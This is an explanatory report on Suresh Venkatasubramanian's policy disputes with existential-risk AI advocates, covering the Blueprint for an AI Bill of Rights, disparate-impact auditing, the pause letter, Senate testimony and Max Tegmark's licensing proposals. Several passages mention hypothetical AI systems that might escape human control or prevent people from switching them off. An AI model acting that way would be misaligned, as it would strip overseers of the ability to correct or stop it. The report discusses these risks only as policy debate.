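# Suresh Venkatasubramanian's disputes with existential-risk-focused AI policy advocates

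## Who is Suresh Venkatasubramanian, and what did existential-risk advocates want in 2023?

Suresh Venkatasubramanian is a professor of computer science and data science at Brown University who studies how automated decisions affect the people subject to them. In 2021 and 2022 he helped write the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (the Blueprint, 2022), a statement of the protections Americans should have against automated systems. Since 2023 he has publicly disagreed with researchers and campaigners who want AI policy to put existential risk first. In this debate, existential risk means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

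The disagreement is part of a wider division between two research communities, usually called AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics focuses on social harms already happening, such as discrimination, while AI safety focuses on dangers from advanced systems, many of which did not exist in 2023.

Two documents brought the existential-risk position to the public in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (the pause letter), an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. The Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Risk* (the extinction statement), a single sentence that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Venkatasubramanian appears never to have answered either directly, but he objected to the priorities behind them in interviews and in a statement to the US Senate.

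### From geometry to discrimination law

Venkatasubramanian began in computational geometry, the study of algorithms for problems about shapes and distances. He received his doctorate from Stanford in 1999, worked at AT&T Labs and joined the University of Utah in 2007. In a 2023 interview for Emerson Collective's podcast series *Technically Optimistic*, he called his earlier self "a very unwoke computer scientist". He had come to machine learning because it also involves high-dimensional geometry. After getting tenure he wanted a new subject, and he asked himself what people would need to know in a world where AI controlled everything they did. He decided they would want to know whether the systems were working for them.

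He found a way to study that over dinner at Haverford College, when a sociologist told him about *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 US Supreme Court ruling. Duke Power, an electricity company, had required intelligence tests and high-school diplomas for certain jobs. The rules did not mention race, but they shut out Black workers far more often than white ones, and the court ruled against the company. The doctrine of disparate impact came from this case. It holds that a neutral-looking rule can be discriminatory because of its unequal results. Lawyers distinguish this from disparate treatment, which is deliberate discrimination. Venkatasubramanian saw that the doctrine suited algorithms, which have no intentions for a court to uncover but produce outcomes that anyone with the records can count.

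He explains the counting with a hiring example. Suppose an employer hires 20% of the men who apply and 5% of the women, so the women's rate is one quarter of the men's. US employment regulators have a rule of thumb for such ratios, called the 80% rule. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) turned this rule into a formal definition, under which a set of decisions has disparate impact if the disadvantaged group's success rate is 80% or less of the other group's. Venkatasubramanian was the paper's corresponding author, and he describes it as his first work on the subject.

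The paper also describes a check that an outsider can run without seeing the algorithm. If nobody can work out an applicant's sex from the other information in the data, then a program using only that information cannot sort applicants by sex. Feldman and colleagues measured the accuracy of such guesses by the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for the two groups, which is 50% for a coin toss. They proved that a data set allows disparate impact exactly when some rule can guess group membership with a balanced error rate of at most 1/2 − β/8, where β is the share of the disadvantaged group that the employer selects. In the hiring example β is 0.05, so the threshold is about 49.4%. A rule that guesses "man" for everyone hired and "woman" for everyone rejected is wrong about 80% of the men and 5% of the women. Its balanced error rate is 42.5%, which is below the threshold, so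 the check flags disparate impact. They note that as β approaches zero, the threshold approaches 50% and discrimination becomes harder to detect.

A low ratio does not prove discrimination. Venkatasubramanian gives the example of a firefighters' test that involves lifting a heavy object overhead. Fewer women than men will pass, but the job may require the lifting. In the Emerson Collective interview, he described a disparity as the first sign of a possible problem and only the first step in a legal inquiry with several stages. An employer can still defend the requirement as a business necessity. People can also dispute the measure itself and, instead of comparing success rates, ask whether the algorithm makes mistakes equally often for men and women. His method leaves room for these disputes, but it starts from a record of what happened to actual applicants.

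### The Blueprint

He took this outlook to Washington for 15 months as an adviser to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The sociologist Alondra Nelson led the creation of the Blueprint there, according to Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*; Mulligan later held a senior post in the same office. After a year of public consultation, the office published five principles in October 2022:

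- Safe and effective systems. Developers should test a system before deployment and monitor it afterwards, and they should be prepared not to deploy it, or to withdraw it.
- Protection from algorithmic discrimination. Designers and users of a system should keep checking it for unjustified differences in how it treats or affects people of different race, sex, age, disability and so on.
- Data privacy. A system should collect only the data it strictly needs, and people should have a say in what happens to their data.
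- Notice and explanation. People should know when an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to a decision about them.
- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback. People should be able to opt out where that is appropriate, and to reach a person who can put an error right.

The second principle covers unjustified "impacts" as well as treatment, which brings the reasoning of *Griggs* into the document. A technical companion, written as a handbook, follows the principles and gives practical steps for applying them. Venkatasubramanian said it was meant to tell developers which questions to ask and which tests to run, so that they could write code from it.

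The Blueprint applies to any automated system, however simple or advanced, that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services. In an interview for Brown University's *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people* (2022), Venkatasubramanian gave the example of an Excel spreadsheet whose score keeps someone in detention before trial, which he considered as bad as a sophisticated AI system that does the same. This rights-based approach governs AI by its effects on people. Mulligan and Bamberger credit the Blueprint with helping to move US policy debate away from models and towards those effects.

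The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights has no legal force. On its second page, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy stated that the document is non-binding, is not US government policy and creates no right enforceable in court. The office also acknowledged that the principles might not fit some law-enforcement work, and it left national security largely to separate safeguards. Venkatasubramanian explained in the next episode of Emerson Collective's *Technically Optimistic* that the strongest tool within the team's reach was an executive order, which the next administration could overturn. The team therefore wrote passages that legislators and agencies could borrow, and by 2023 he saw some legislators and agencies doing so.

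In the same interview he described the Blueprint as "codifying all the things we've discovered systems fail to do". He considered it an elementary requirement of software engineering that a product do what its makers claim, and he found it "ridiculous" that companies were releasing untested systems on the public. The Blueprint's foreword gives examples of such failures: unsafe or biased tools for patient care, hiring and credit algorithms that reproduce old inequities, and social media companies that track people without their knowledge.

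### What the pause letter and the extinction statement asked for

The Future of Life Institute, whose cofounders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn, released the pause letter in March 2023, days after OpenAI launched GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple's Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 30,000. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff had written the letter in consultation with experts such as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several nonprofits. It also said that not all signatories agreed with every word, and that someone had maliciously added false names to an early list.

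The central request was that all AI laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The halt was to be public, verifiable and joined by every major developer. If the companies did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, subject to outside audit and strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research and products already on the market could continue. The Future of Life Institute suggested measuring a system's power by the total computation used to train it.

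In the letter, the Future of Life Institute also asked governments for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Much of this has little to do with extinction. Two of the four dangers the institute put to readers as questions were propaganda and the automation of all jobs. The other two were nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control of civilisation. The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 AI ethics paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues.

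The extinction statement, published on May 30, 2023, was far narrower and proposed no policy. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit directed by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, wrote that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, as with pandemics, nuclear war and other "societal-scale risks". The Center said it wanted to make severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed it. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who headed companies building AI. Leaders of Meta did not sign, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

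The Future of Life Institute endorsed the sentence the same day and proposed policies, which the sentence had not. In *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (2023), it recommended treaties modeled on those for nuclear and biological weapons. It also recommended requiring government approval before anyone deploys a system above a set level of capability, with developers having to prove that the system is suitable. The institute repeated its call for a pause and complained that after two months there had been "no hint" of one.

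### Why they would not wait for evidence of harm

The first argument for acting early is that nobody could study an existential catastrophe afterwards and change the rules, as regulators of aircraft or medicines can after an accident. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defines an existential catastrophe as a disaster from which humanity could not recover, which includes a permanent dystopia as well as extinction.

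In their view, there may also be very little time between the first sign of danger and the disaster, as with a gas leak in a rocket or a virus that is already spreading. Safety is also hard to add late. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report for the US Defense Department which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. The Future of Life Institute suspected that the leading laboratories would like to pause but feared losing ground to rivals, and a joint commitment would remove that fear.

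The institute assumed that AI able to match the best humans at almost any task was possible and closer than many had expected, though it conceded this might be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues rely less on that assumption, because they think a few specific abilities, such as hacking or helping to design a pathogen, would be enough for a catastrophe. Their best evidence is a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system for finding non-toxic drugs and changed its settings to reward toxicity. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. A list of molecules is not a usable weapon, let alone one that could end humanity, but the experiment did show that an existing system had a dangerous ability.

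They also reject the argument that AI's benefits justify the risk of extinction. Because extinction is permanent, they want developers to go slowly until the risk is negligible, for example, less than 0.001% per century. It is hard to see what measurement could confirm a risk that low for a technology with so short a history.

None of these advocates denied that AI was already hurting people. The Center for AI Safety called it crucial to deal with harms "already being felt across the world", and Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* listed discrimination among them.

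### Two starting points

Both sides wanted AI systems tested before release, and both cited the US Food and Drug Administration as a model. Venkatasubramanian told Brown University in 2022 that people can trust a prescription drug because the agency keeps untested ones off the market. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute asked for a similar approval process. But a drug trial has to test for something specific, and the two sides draw on different sources to decide what AI tests should look for.

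Venkatasubramanian starts from documented harm to identifiable people, such as the woman the employer turned down and the defendant held because of a score. Investigators can count and compare such cases, and sometimes they will find an innocent explanation. Existential-risk advocates are concerned with the possible behaviour of systems that nobody has built yet. They have no past cases to count, and they are trying to prevent the one that would settle the question. So they argue from pandemics and nuclear weapons, from small-scale experiments like the one with the drug-finding system, and from the incentives of companies in a race.

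Under the Blueprint, designers should also guard against future harms from "unintended, yet foreseeable" uses, so the contrast is not quite between past and future. A hiring tool's next failure is foreseeable because other hiring tools have failed in the same way, but in 2023 there was no earlier case of an AI system escaping human control.

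## What has he said against putting existential risk first?

Venkatasubramanian had settled on his priorities before either open letter came out. In *Hearing on AI* (2023), testimony to a Senate committee two weeks before the pause letter, he described a decade of research on how automated systems affect people's rights, opportunities and access to services. That October, after both letters had become famous, he introduced himself to senators in almost the same words.

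He appears to have made his case through joint statements, interview answers and a short video rather than in a sustained essay. As a result, some familiar objections to existential-risk advocates are only partly his, and others belong to critics readers might easily group him with.

### The FAccT statement and the bias letter

In June 2023 he signed a statement from the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a leading academic meeting on AI ethics. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, more than 150 people signed early on, including Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the Blueprint. The list later passed 250. VentureBeat contrasted the statement with the pause letter and the extinction statement because its signatories focused on harms AI was already causing.

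They welcomed calls to develop AI in ways that protect the public interest and fundamental rights. Their examples of harm were biased or inaccurate algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare, and language models that worsen manipulation and misinformation. They wrote that their research had anticipated harms from systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", a range the Blueprint also covers. They ended with an appeal to policymakers: "We already have tools to help build a safer technological future".

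The Future of Life Institute wanted a pause to give people time to write new safety rules. The FAccT signatories believed that researchers had already worked out how to design, audit and resist AI systems, and that governments should use this knowledge. Both could be right, because they had different systems in mind. An auditor may know how to compare hiring rates for men and women without knowing how to test whether a future model would resist being shut down. A pause would not have helped a patient denied treatment by an existing algorithm.

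Signing this statement is weak evidence that someone is hostile to work on existential risk. The text does not mention extinction or a pause. Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the preoccupation with extinction, signed it, but so did Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long argued that people may be unable to control advanced AI. When Nelson shared the statement on Twitter, she quoted a working group she belonged to, which, VentureBeat reported, held that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both deserved urgent attention. By signing it, Venkatasubramanian committed himself only to the claim that governments should act now on what researchers already know.

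He later signed another letter with a similar message, *Affirming the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*, published in 2025 or later. More than 200 researchers affirmed that AI can worsen discrimination, even when its makers and users mean well, and urged governments not to discard a decade of policy against it. In a footnote, they cited the first *International AI Safety Report*, a 2025 review with contributions from 96 experts, for its discussion of harm from bias. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known existential-risk advocates, also signed the letter, publicly agreeing with Venkatasubramanian on the need for rules against discrimination. Bengio had previously signed the extinction statement and advised on the pause letter.

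### "It's us"

In July 2025 he spoke more directly about fears of AI itself. Brown University's *Brown computer scientist on generative AI’s opportunities, threats* introduced a short video interview with three worries: that AI will take away creativity, eliminate jobs and take over the planet. The university summarised his view as being that "many of those fears are overblown". Both the list and the word "overblown" are the university's, and it is unclear from "many" how he would judge each fear.

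Venkatasubramanian said of AI, "It's not alive. It's not conscious. It's us." The university paraphrased him as also arguing that AI, like a calculator, is another technology that expands what people can do, and that people decide how to develop and use it. According to the producers of Brown's podcast Trending Globally, he said in a 2023 episode that AI had been around for some time and that a serious conversation about its place in society was long overdue.

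He was more specific about jobs. He thought a system giving "B-minus / C-plus answers" might replace someone who works at that standard, but not someone whose work needs creativity, thought or experience. He was judging only "systems in existence today", meaning those of mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. His remark about life and consciousness has no such time limit, because it concerns what AI is, not how well it performs.

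Existential-risk advocates can accept most of that remark, since their argument does not require AI to be alive or conscious. The drug-finding system that proposed chemical weapons was neither, and the case fits "It's us" well because people made the choice that turned a useful tool into a dangerous one. The pause letter was also based on the idea that people decide how to develop AI, since it called for them to decide differently.

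The two sides disagree about loss of control. A calculator does nothing between keystrokes, so its user always directs it. Existential-risk advocates worry about systems that pursue a goal through many steps without a person choosing each one, and that might find ways to prevent anyone from stopping them. "It's us" would still be the right answer to who is responsible for such a system, because people built it, but being responsible for a system does not guarantee being able to correct it or switch it off.

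### How much evidence is enough?

Many critics go further than Venkatasubramanian did in the video and argue that the evidence for an AI catastrophe is too weak to guide policy. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied to them in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He was answering an editorial in *Nature*, whose editors wanted people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks.

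Price argues from ordinary risk management that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. If a disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, for example, a one in 10,000 chance of it amounts to an average loss of 800,000 lives. Anyone who wants to dismiss the danger therefore has to show that it is extraordinarily unlikely, not just call it speculative or say that it probably will not happen.

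The weak point is the probability. At one in ten billion, the same disaster would kill fewer than one person on average, and without past cases nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth. Price's principle also covers any other imaginable disaster that nobody can rule out, so a government cannot use it alone to decide which one to deal with first. The principle is a good reason to study existential risk but a much weaker one for placing it above everything else. Price did not ask for that ranking, and recommended a coordinated approach to present and future risks.

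The sceptics' case has gaps too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, found that they make it mostly in popular media and that hardly any scholarly work sets it out systematically. It names a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as one exception. Venkatasubramanian's video is an example of this popular commentary. He spoke a few sentences to a general audience and did not discuss the specific routes to catastrophe that existential-risk advocates describe, such as an AI system helping someone to design a pathogen.

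### Whom the warnings benefit

Another common objection is that talk of extinction helps the largest AI companies by making their products sound immensely powerful and encouraging governments to treat those companies' leaders as the natural experts on regulation. Venkatasubramanian voiced a related concern, though not about extinction, in the 2023 interview with Emerson Collective. He said technology should benefit everyone, especially "people whose voices often don't get heard", and contrasted them with the big technology companies.

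Other guests on the podcast made the remarks about existential risk. The Oxford social scientist Phil Howard called such risks "far in the future" and said discussing them sometimes led to "unhelpful places". The host, Raffi Krikorian, recalled that Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology thought existential risk was the only thing worth talking about, while the journalism professor Meredith Broussard asked why anyone was talking about it. Krikorian asked Venkatasubramanian about the Blueprint and the public good instead.

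The Future of Life Institute answered the charge of helping large companies by saying that its pause would apply only to "a very small pool of actors" able to train models beyond GPT-4. A pause that stops the leading companies but not their smaller competitors seems unlikely to help the leaders. This reply is weaker for a permanent licensing system, because large companies can more easily afford the lawyers and tests that a licence requires. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed such a system to the Senate in May 2023, but he wanted licences only above a certain level of capability. The effect on smaller companies would therefore depend on where a government set that level.

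Companies can also gain from dismissing existential risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* gives the example of Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, who said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. Meta was building some of the most capable models and would have had to obey any rules for them. A company's interest is a reason to check its claims carefully, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real.

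### Who gets to decide

Venkatasubramanian is clearer about who should help make decisions about AI. When Emerson Collective asked him to define the public good, he began by saying that his was "by no means the only expertise". He had just returned from a workshop with community advocates who deal with technology that others use to "surveil, supervise and govern their lives". They had told him what the technology did badly and what it could do well, and he thought the public interest included both.

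He connected this to what he calls the algorithmic lens. He said people once tended to treat whatever a market produced as the truth and have begun to treat the output of algorithms the same way. A lender that does not know who will repay a loan, for example, relies on a neural network's prediction. He considered this lens distorted and wanted computer scientists to find out what it hides and change the questions they ask. People subject to such a system can help because they know things about their own lives that its designers did not record. In *Can AI be as safe as our seatbelts?*, a podcast episode from the nonprofit EqualAI, he traced AI's current problems to a failure of imagination and again called for more diverse voices in its development, according to the episode's summary.

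This dispute became international in November 2023, when the UK government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Venkatasubramanian appears to have made no direct public comment on the summit, but critics objected to its agenda and guest list in the way his views on participation would suggest. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the purpose as identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The first roundtable dealt with the misuse of such models as a risk to global safety, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). A system that sorts benefit claims or job applications would usually have fallen outside that scope, however much harm it did.

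The guests at the UK's AI Safety Summit included governments, including those of the United States and China, academics, and senior executives from the leading AI companies. The law firm Allen & Overy noted in *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do* that nonprofit organisations in particular criticised the guest list. The UK government called the discussion "broad and inclusive", but civil society participants disagreed. In a joint statement, which the AI Now Institute published as *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, they wrote that the organisers had invited only a small part of their field and that their views were those of "a limited few". They warned that treating a narrow section of the industry as the main experts on AI risk would concentrate power further.

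They also asked for enforcement of existing laws, independent testing at every stage of a system's development and use, and legal liability when things go wrong. They wrote that companies should not be allowed to "mark their own homework". Nelson signed, but Venkatasubramanian did not. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, also signed, so at least one group concerned about catastrophe supported wider participation.

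Existential-risk advocates can defend a narrow summit on practical grounds. Rival governments are more likely to agree on a few shared dangers than on everything AI does, and the countries at Bletchley Park, including China, did agree on a declaration about AI safety. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, acknowledged that the summit had pushed long-term risks to the front of the discussion but still judged it a substantive contribution to global AI governance. This defence justifies limiting the agenda more than it justifies limiting who attends. Even a meeting devoted to frontier AI has to decide which risks are acceptable and who should bear them, and expertise in building the models does not qualify anyone to decide that for other people.

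## How did his proposals to the Senate differ from those of existential-risk advocates?

On October 24, 2023, about a week before the Bletchley Park summit, Venkatasubramanian attended the second AI Insight Forum with Max Tegmark, a leading existential-risk advocate and president of the Future of Life Institute. The forums were nine closed meetings that Senator Chuck Schumer held with experts in late 2023. Each man filed a written statement of what he wanted from Congress. Venkatasubramanian had already set out his position at a public Senate hearing in March, where a senator asked him about the dangers of advanced AI.

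### The March hearing

Venkatasubramanian testified to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on March 8 with two other witnesses. Alexandra Reeve Givens led the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and Jason Matheny headed the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit policy research institute. Matheny talked about national security and did not mention extinction, according to the committee's official transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). But several of Matheny's proposals resemble those of existential-risk advocates.

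Matheny feared that AI would help people create cyber weapons, disinformation and pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature". In his written testimony, Matheny (2023) listed eight actions for national security agencies. One was to consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and how its owners use it. He also urged special caution about releasing large language models openly, and a month later he called for a licensing regime, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023).

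Venkatasubramanian was more worried about AI that does not work. In his written testimony, he described cameras in delivery vans that penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, which cost some drivers a bonus. He also described a policing algorithm that kept sending officers to neighbourhoods they already patrolled regularly, because it relied on data from earlier arrests. He asked Congress to write protections like the Blueprint's into law for both private companies and government, along with independent testing and clear responsibility for each system. He told the senators that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was perhaps the best body to oversee the companies.

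He also denied in writing that AI was "about to bring about the downfall of humanity", a phrase he left out when he spoke. But at the end of the hearing, the chairman, Gary Peters, asked all three witnesses how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like abilities, was in the near future. "AGI does not keep me up at night," Venkatasubramanian replied. He worried about people going to jail because of a software error, and he thought the problem would be the same if a more advanced system made it. He expected more powerful systems to cause the same harms as existing ones, so he thought rules written for today's harms would adapt as the technology improved.

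Matheny answered the same question with "I do not know". He recommended steps he thought worthwhile whether AGI was near or far, including third-party testing and better knowledge of where large amounts of computing power go.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether new systems will only repeat old failures on a larger scale, as Venkatasubramanian expects. If they do, a government that deals with today's failures will be well prepared. Matheny's pathogen is a possible exception. An auditor can examine the records of a court that uses a faulty program, but checks on bail or hiring decisions would miss someone secretly designing a pathogen. Some of the harms most likely to differ from past failures are in national security. When Senator Jacky Rosen asked Venkatasubramanian about using AI against malware, he passed the question to Matheny, saying Matheny had much more expertise in that field.

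### What each man asked for in October

The forum's subject was innovation, and both men argued that rules would help it. In *The AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, Venkatasubramanian (2023) recalled that traffic moved much more slowly in the town where he grew up because its roads had few marked lanes. He called the choice between equity and innovation a false one. For example, researchers developed ways to explain an algorithm's decisions partly so that people could appeal them, and scientists have since used the same methods to make discoveries in cosmology and chemistry.

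In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, Tegmark (2023) cited the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as a warning. He argued that better oversight could probably have prevented the accident, and that the public reaction stopped construction of new American reactors for decades. A similar disaster could do the same to AI. The two comparisons illustrate the argument well, but they are not evidence of how AI companies would respond to regulation.

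In his October statement, Venkatasubramanian asked whom innovation was for and wanted Congress to start with people whom technology had already harmed or excluded. He did not mention extinction. Tegmark warned that AI could "even wipe out humanity" and divided it into three classes. Narrow systems do one task or work in one field. Controllable general-purpose systems do many tasks, at up to roughly the level of the brightest people and perhaps beyond it in some fields. Uncontrollable systems, or superintelligence, would far exceed people at virtually all mental tasks. Tegmark thought the first two classes could provide nearly all the benefits anyone had yet imagined, and attributed this view to unnamed experts.

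| | Venkatasubramanian | Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI systems that affect people's lives | Highly capable general-purpose systems, and narrow systems in high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure |
| What triggers a duty | The system's effect on people | Its capability, the computing power behind it or a high-risk use |
| Main duties | Test for safety, effectiveness and discrimination; collect little data; explain decisions | Pass an audit and obtain a licence before deployment; keep the system secure; report problems |
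| Who checks | An independent authority, or a body accountable to the public | Independent auditors and a central federal authority |
| Who may build | Everyone, with public resources to help | Developers who register large computing purchases and training runs; for now, nobody may build uncontrollable systems |

Venkatasubramanian and the existential-risk advocates agreed that companies should not be the only judges of their own products. Venkatasubramanian wanted developers to "show their work" to an independent authority. He rejected the objection that this would expose trade secrets, arguing that makers of cars, planes and drugs already do it without losing theirs. Tegmark also used aircraft and medicines as models, and repeated his institute's earlier demand that developers prove a system suitable before deploying it. Venkatasubramanian did not say whether the independent authority could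 block a release.

Venkatasubramanian and the existential-risk advocates disagreed most sharply about who should have access to the most powerful systems. He thought everyone should. He argued that wider access would bring in ideas from people the industry had left out and increase competition in a field that only a few companies could afford to enter. To help with this, he asked Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give academic researchers computing power, data and tools. He also thought systems become safer when anyone can test them for weaknesses, citing an exercise at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference in which members of the public tried to make AI models misbehave.

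Tegmark wanted government licences for AI models to limit the publication of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. He called publication "an irreversible act" that makes a system virtually impossible to control.

Venkatasubramanian did not mention model weights, and part of his case for access is compatible with Tegmark's limits. People at DEF CON tested the models by typing prompts, which does not require a company to publish anything. His argument about competition is harder to reconcile with those limits, because if a small company can use a model only through its owner, the owner can raise the price or cut off access.

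The other clear conflict was over narrow systems. In fields such as finance, healthcare, education and employment, Tegmark thought existing rules "may be sufficient, or require only minor adjustments". Venkatasubramanian, who had studied the harm automated systems do in these fields, wanted new legislation.

### A biased hiring tool

In March, Venkatasubramanian told the senators about a company that trained a program on its own hiring records. The program learned to recognise signs that applicants were women, such as attendance at Smith College, a women's college, and rejected those applicants. He explained that more data would not have solved the problem if the data reflected the same biased decisions.

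Under his proposals, the company would have to compare the program's results for men and women before using it, show them to an independent authority, and keep checking afterwards. An applicant would know that a program had assessed her and why it had turned her down, and she could ask a person to reconsider. Because the program had copied past decisions, managers could also use its errors to find where their own hiring had been unfair.

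Under Tegmark's proposals, a rejected job applicant would rely mostly on existing employment law. That law gives her some protection, because disparate impact allows her to sue over a rule's unequal results. His central authority would advise other agencies on AI, presumably including those that enforce employment law. He wanted licences for narrow systems in high-risk uses, but his only example was critical infrastructure, and he listed employment among the fields where existing rules might be enough. His liability proposal would not help the applicant either, because it applies to developers of advanced general-purpose systems.

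A person has to suspect that something went wrong before she can sue. Givens told the committee that people often do not know a program is assessing them, and that regulators do not know either. This is a strong reason to prefer Venkatasubramanian's approach here, since he would require the company to look for bias and disclose it without waiting for a complaint.

The result is less clear if the employer builds its tool on a general-purpose model. Tegmark's auditors would examine that model for safety and ethical problems before its release, but they could not foresee every employer's job requirements or set of applicants. As Givens pointed out, one company often designs a tool that many others use in different settings, so someone would still have to test the tool where it is used.

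### A powerful model with published weights

A harder case for Venkatasubramanian is a company that wants to build a general-purpose model more capable than any before it and publish the weights. Under Tegmark's proposals, the company would register the computing hardware and the training run. Auditors would review the company's safety and security plans before training began. Before release, they would assess the finished model, including the risks of publishing its weights. The company would also have to show that the expected benefits outweighed the risks. The government could then license the model but forbid the company to publish the weights, so customers could use it only on the company's terms.

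The company would also be liable if its model caused harm. Tegmark wanted Congress to make clear that Section 230, a law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI developers, even when a user wrote the prompt.

Under Venkatasubramanian's proposals, the company would test the model for safety, effectiveness and discrimination and show the results to an independent authority. It would not need a licence to build the model. His three reasons for access support publishing the model, because researchers could inspect it and small companies could build on it. But he did not say what should happen if the tests found that the model could help someone design a pathogen. The Blueprint advises against deploying unsafe systems, but the company would not have to follow that advice.

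He based his argument about security on decades of experience with computer systems. When an outsider finds a flaw in ordinary software, the maker can issue a fix, and most users have good reason to install it. But someone who wants to misuse an AI model can keep the old copy, which the company cannot take back. Open testing therefore works well against flaws that hurt a model's users, but protects much less against users who want to hurt other people.

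Tegmark did not say how capable a model must be before it needs a licence, and a low threshold would shut out the researchers and small companies Venkatasubramanian wanted to help. Tegmark also wanted no licences for uncontrollable systems until people could be "absolutely certain" that the safeguards were sufficient. No test could provide that certainty, so his condition would in practice ban those systems permanently.

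Congress could adopt both Venkatasubramanian's rules for hiring tools and Tegmark's for general-purpose models, since the two sets of rules mostly apply to different systems. It would still have to decide whether to favour open access or control for the most capable models.

### What happened in the room

The October forum's 21 attendees included the investors Marc Andreessen and John Doerr, Derrick Johnson of the civil rights organisation NAACP, and Alondra Nelson. Venkatasubramanian told TIME that everyone raised a hand when Schumer asked whether AI innovation would need significant federal funding. He was "pleasantly surprised" that many people from business argued forcefully for regulation. In VentureBeat's *Insiders say latest closed-door Senate AI meeting was encouraging*, he called the mood positive but wished the group had spent more time on specific regulatory frameworks. He also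 noted that there was no forum about civil rights.

Tegmark was less satisfied. He told TIME that he had tried to raise the "crazy, reckless race toward superintelligence" and that another attendee had shut him down. He compared the experience to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which people refuse to take an approaching comet seriously. The Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough* gives a milder version, in which a fellow speaker had recommended that they not address superintelligence at the event. Neither outlet named the person or suggested that it was Venkatasubramanian.

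Venkatasubramanian and Tegmark both left wanting more attention to their own subjects. The senators held a forum on Tegmark's subject in December, where they discussed the risks of AI, including doomsday scenarios. None of the nine forums had civil rights as its title, although one dealt with "high impact uses" of AI.

### The 2024 roadmap

Schumer and three colleagues, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their conclusions in May 2024 as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. Their most concrete recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence, a figure they took from an earlier national security commission. They mostly asked Senate committees to consider or explore possible regulation.

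The senators endorsed the CREATE AI Act and supported a federal privacy law that would address data minimisation (collecting only the data a system needs), both of which Venkatasubramanian had asked for. They offered much less on discrimination. They wanted existing civil rights law to apply to AI, but wrote only that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact" and encouraged committees to explore how AI affects different groups.

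The senators came closer to Tegmark on what should trigger regulation. They had heard proposals to classify systems by use or by computing power, but favoured rules based on what a system can do. They also asked committees to decide when to require an evaluation before release, to study open and closed models, and to estimate the likelihood and dangers of AGI. They did not endorse licences or a ban on superintelligence.

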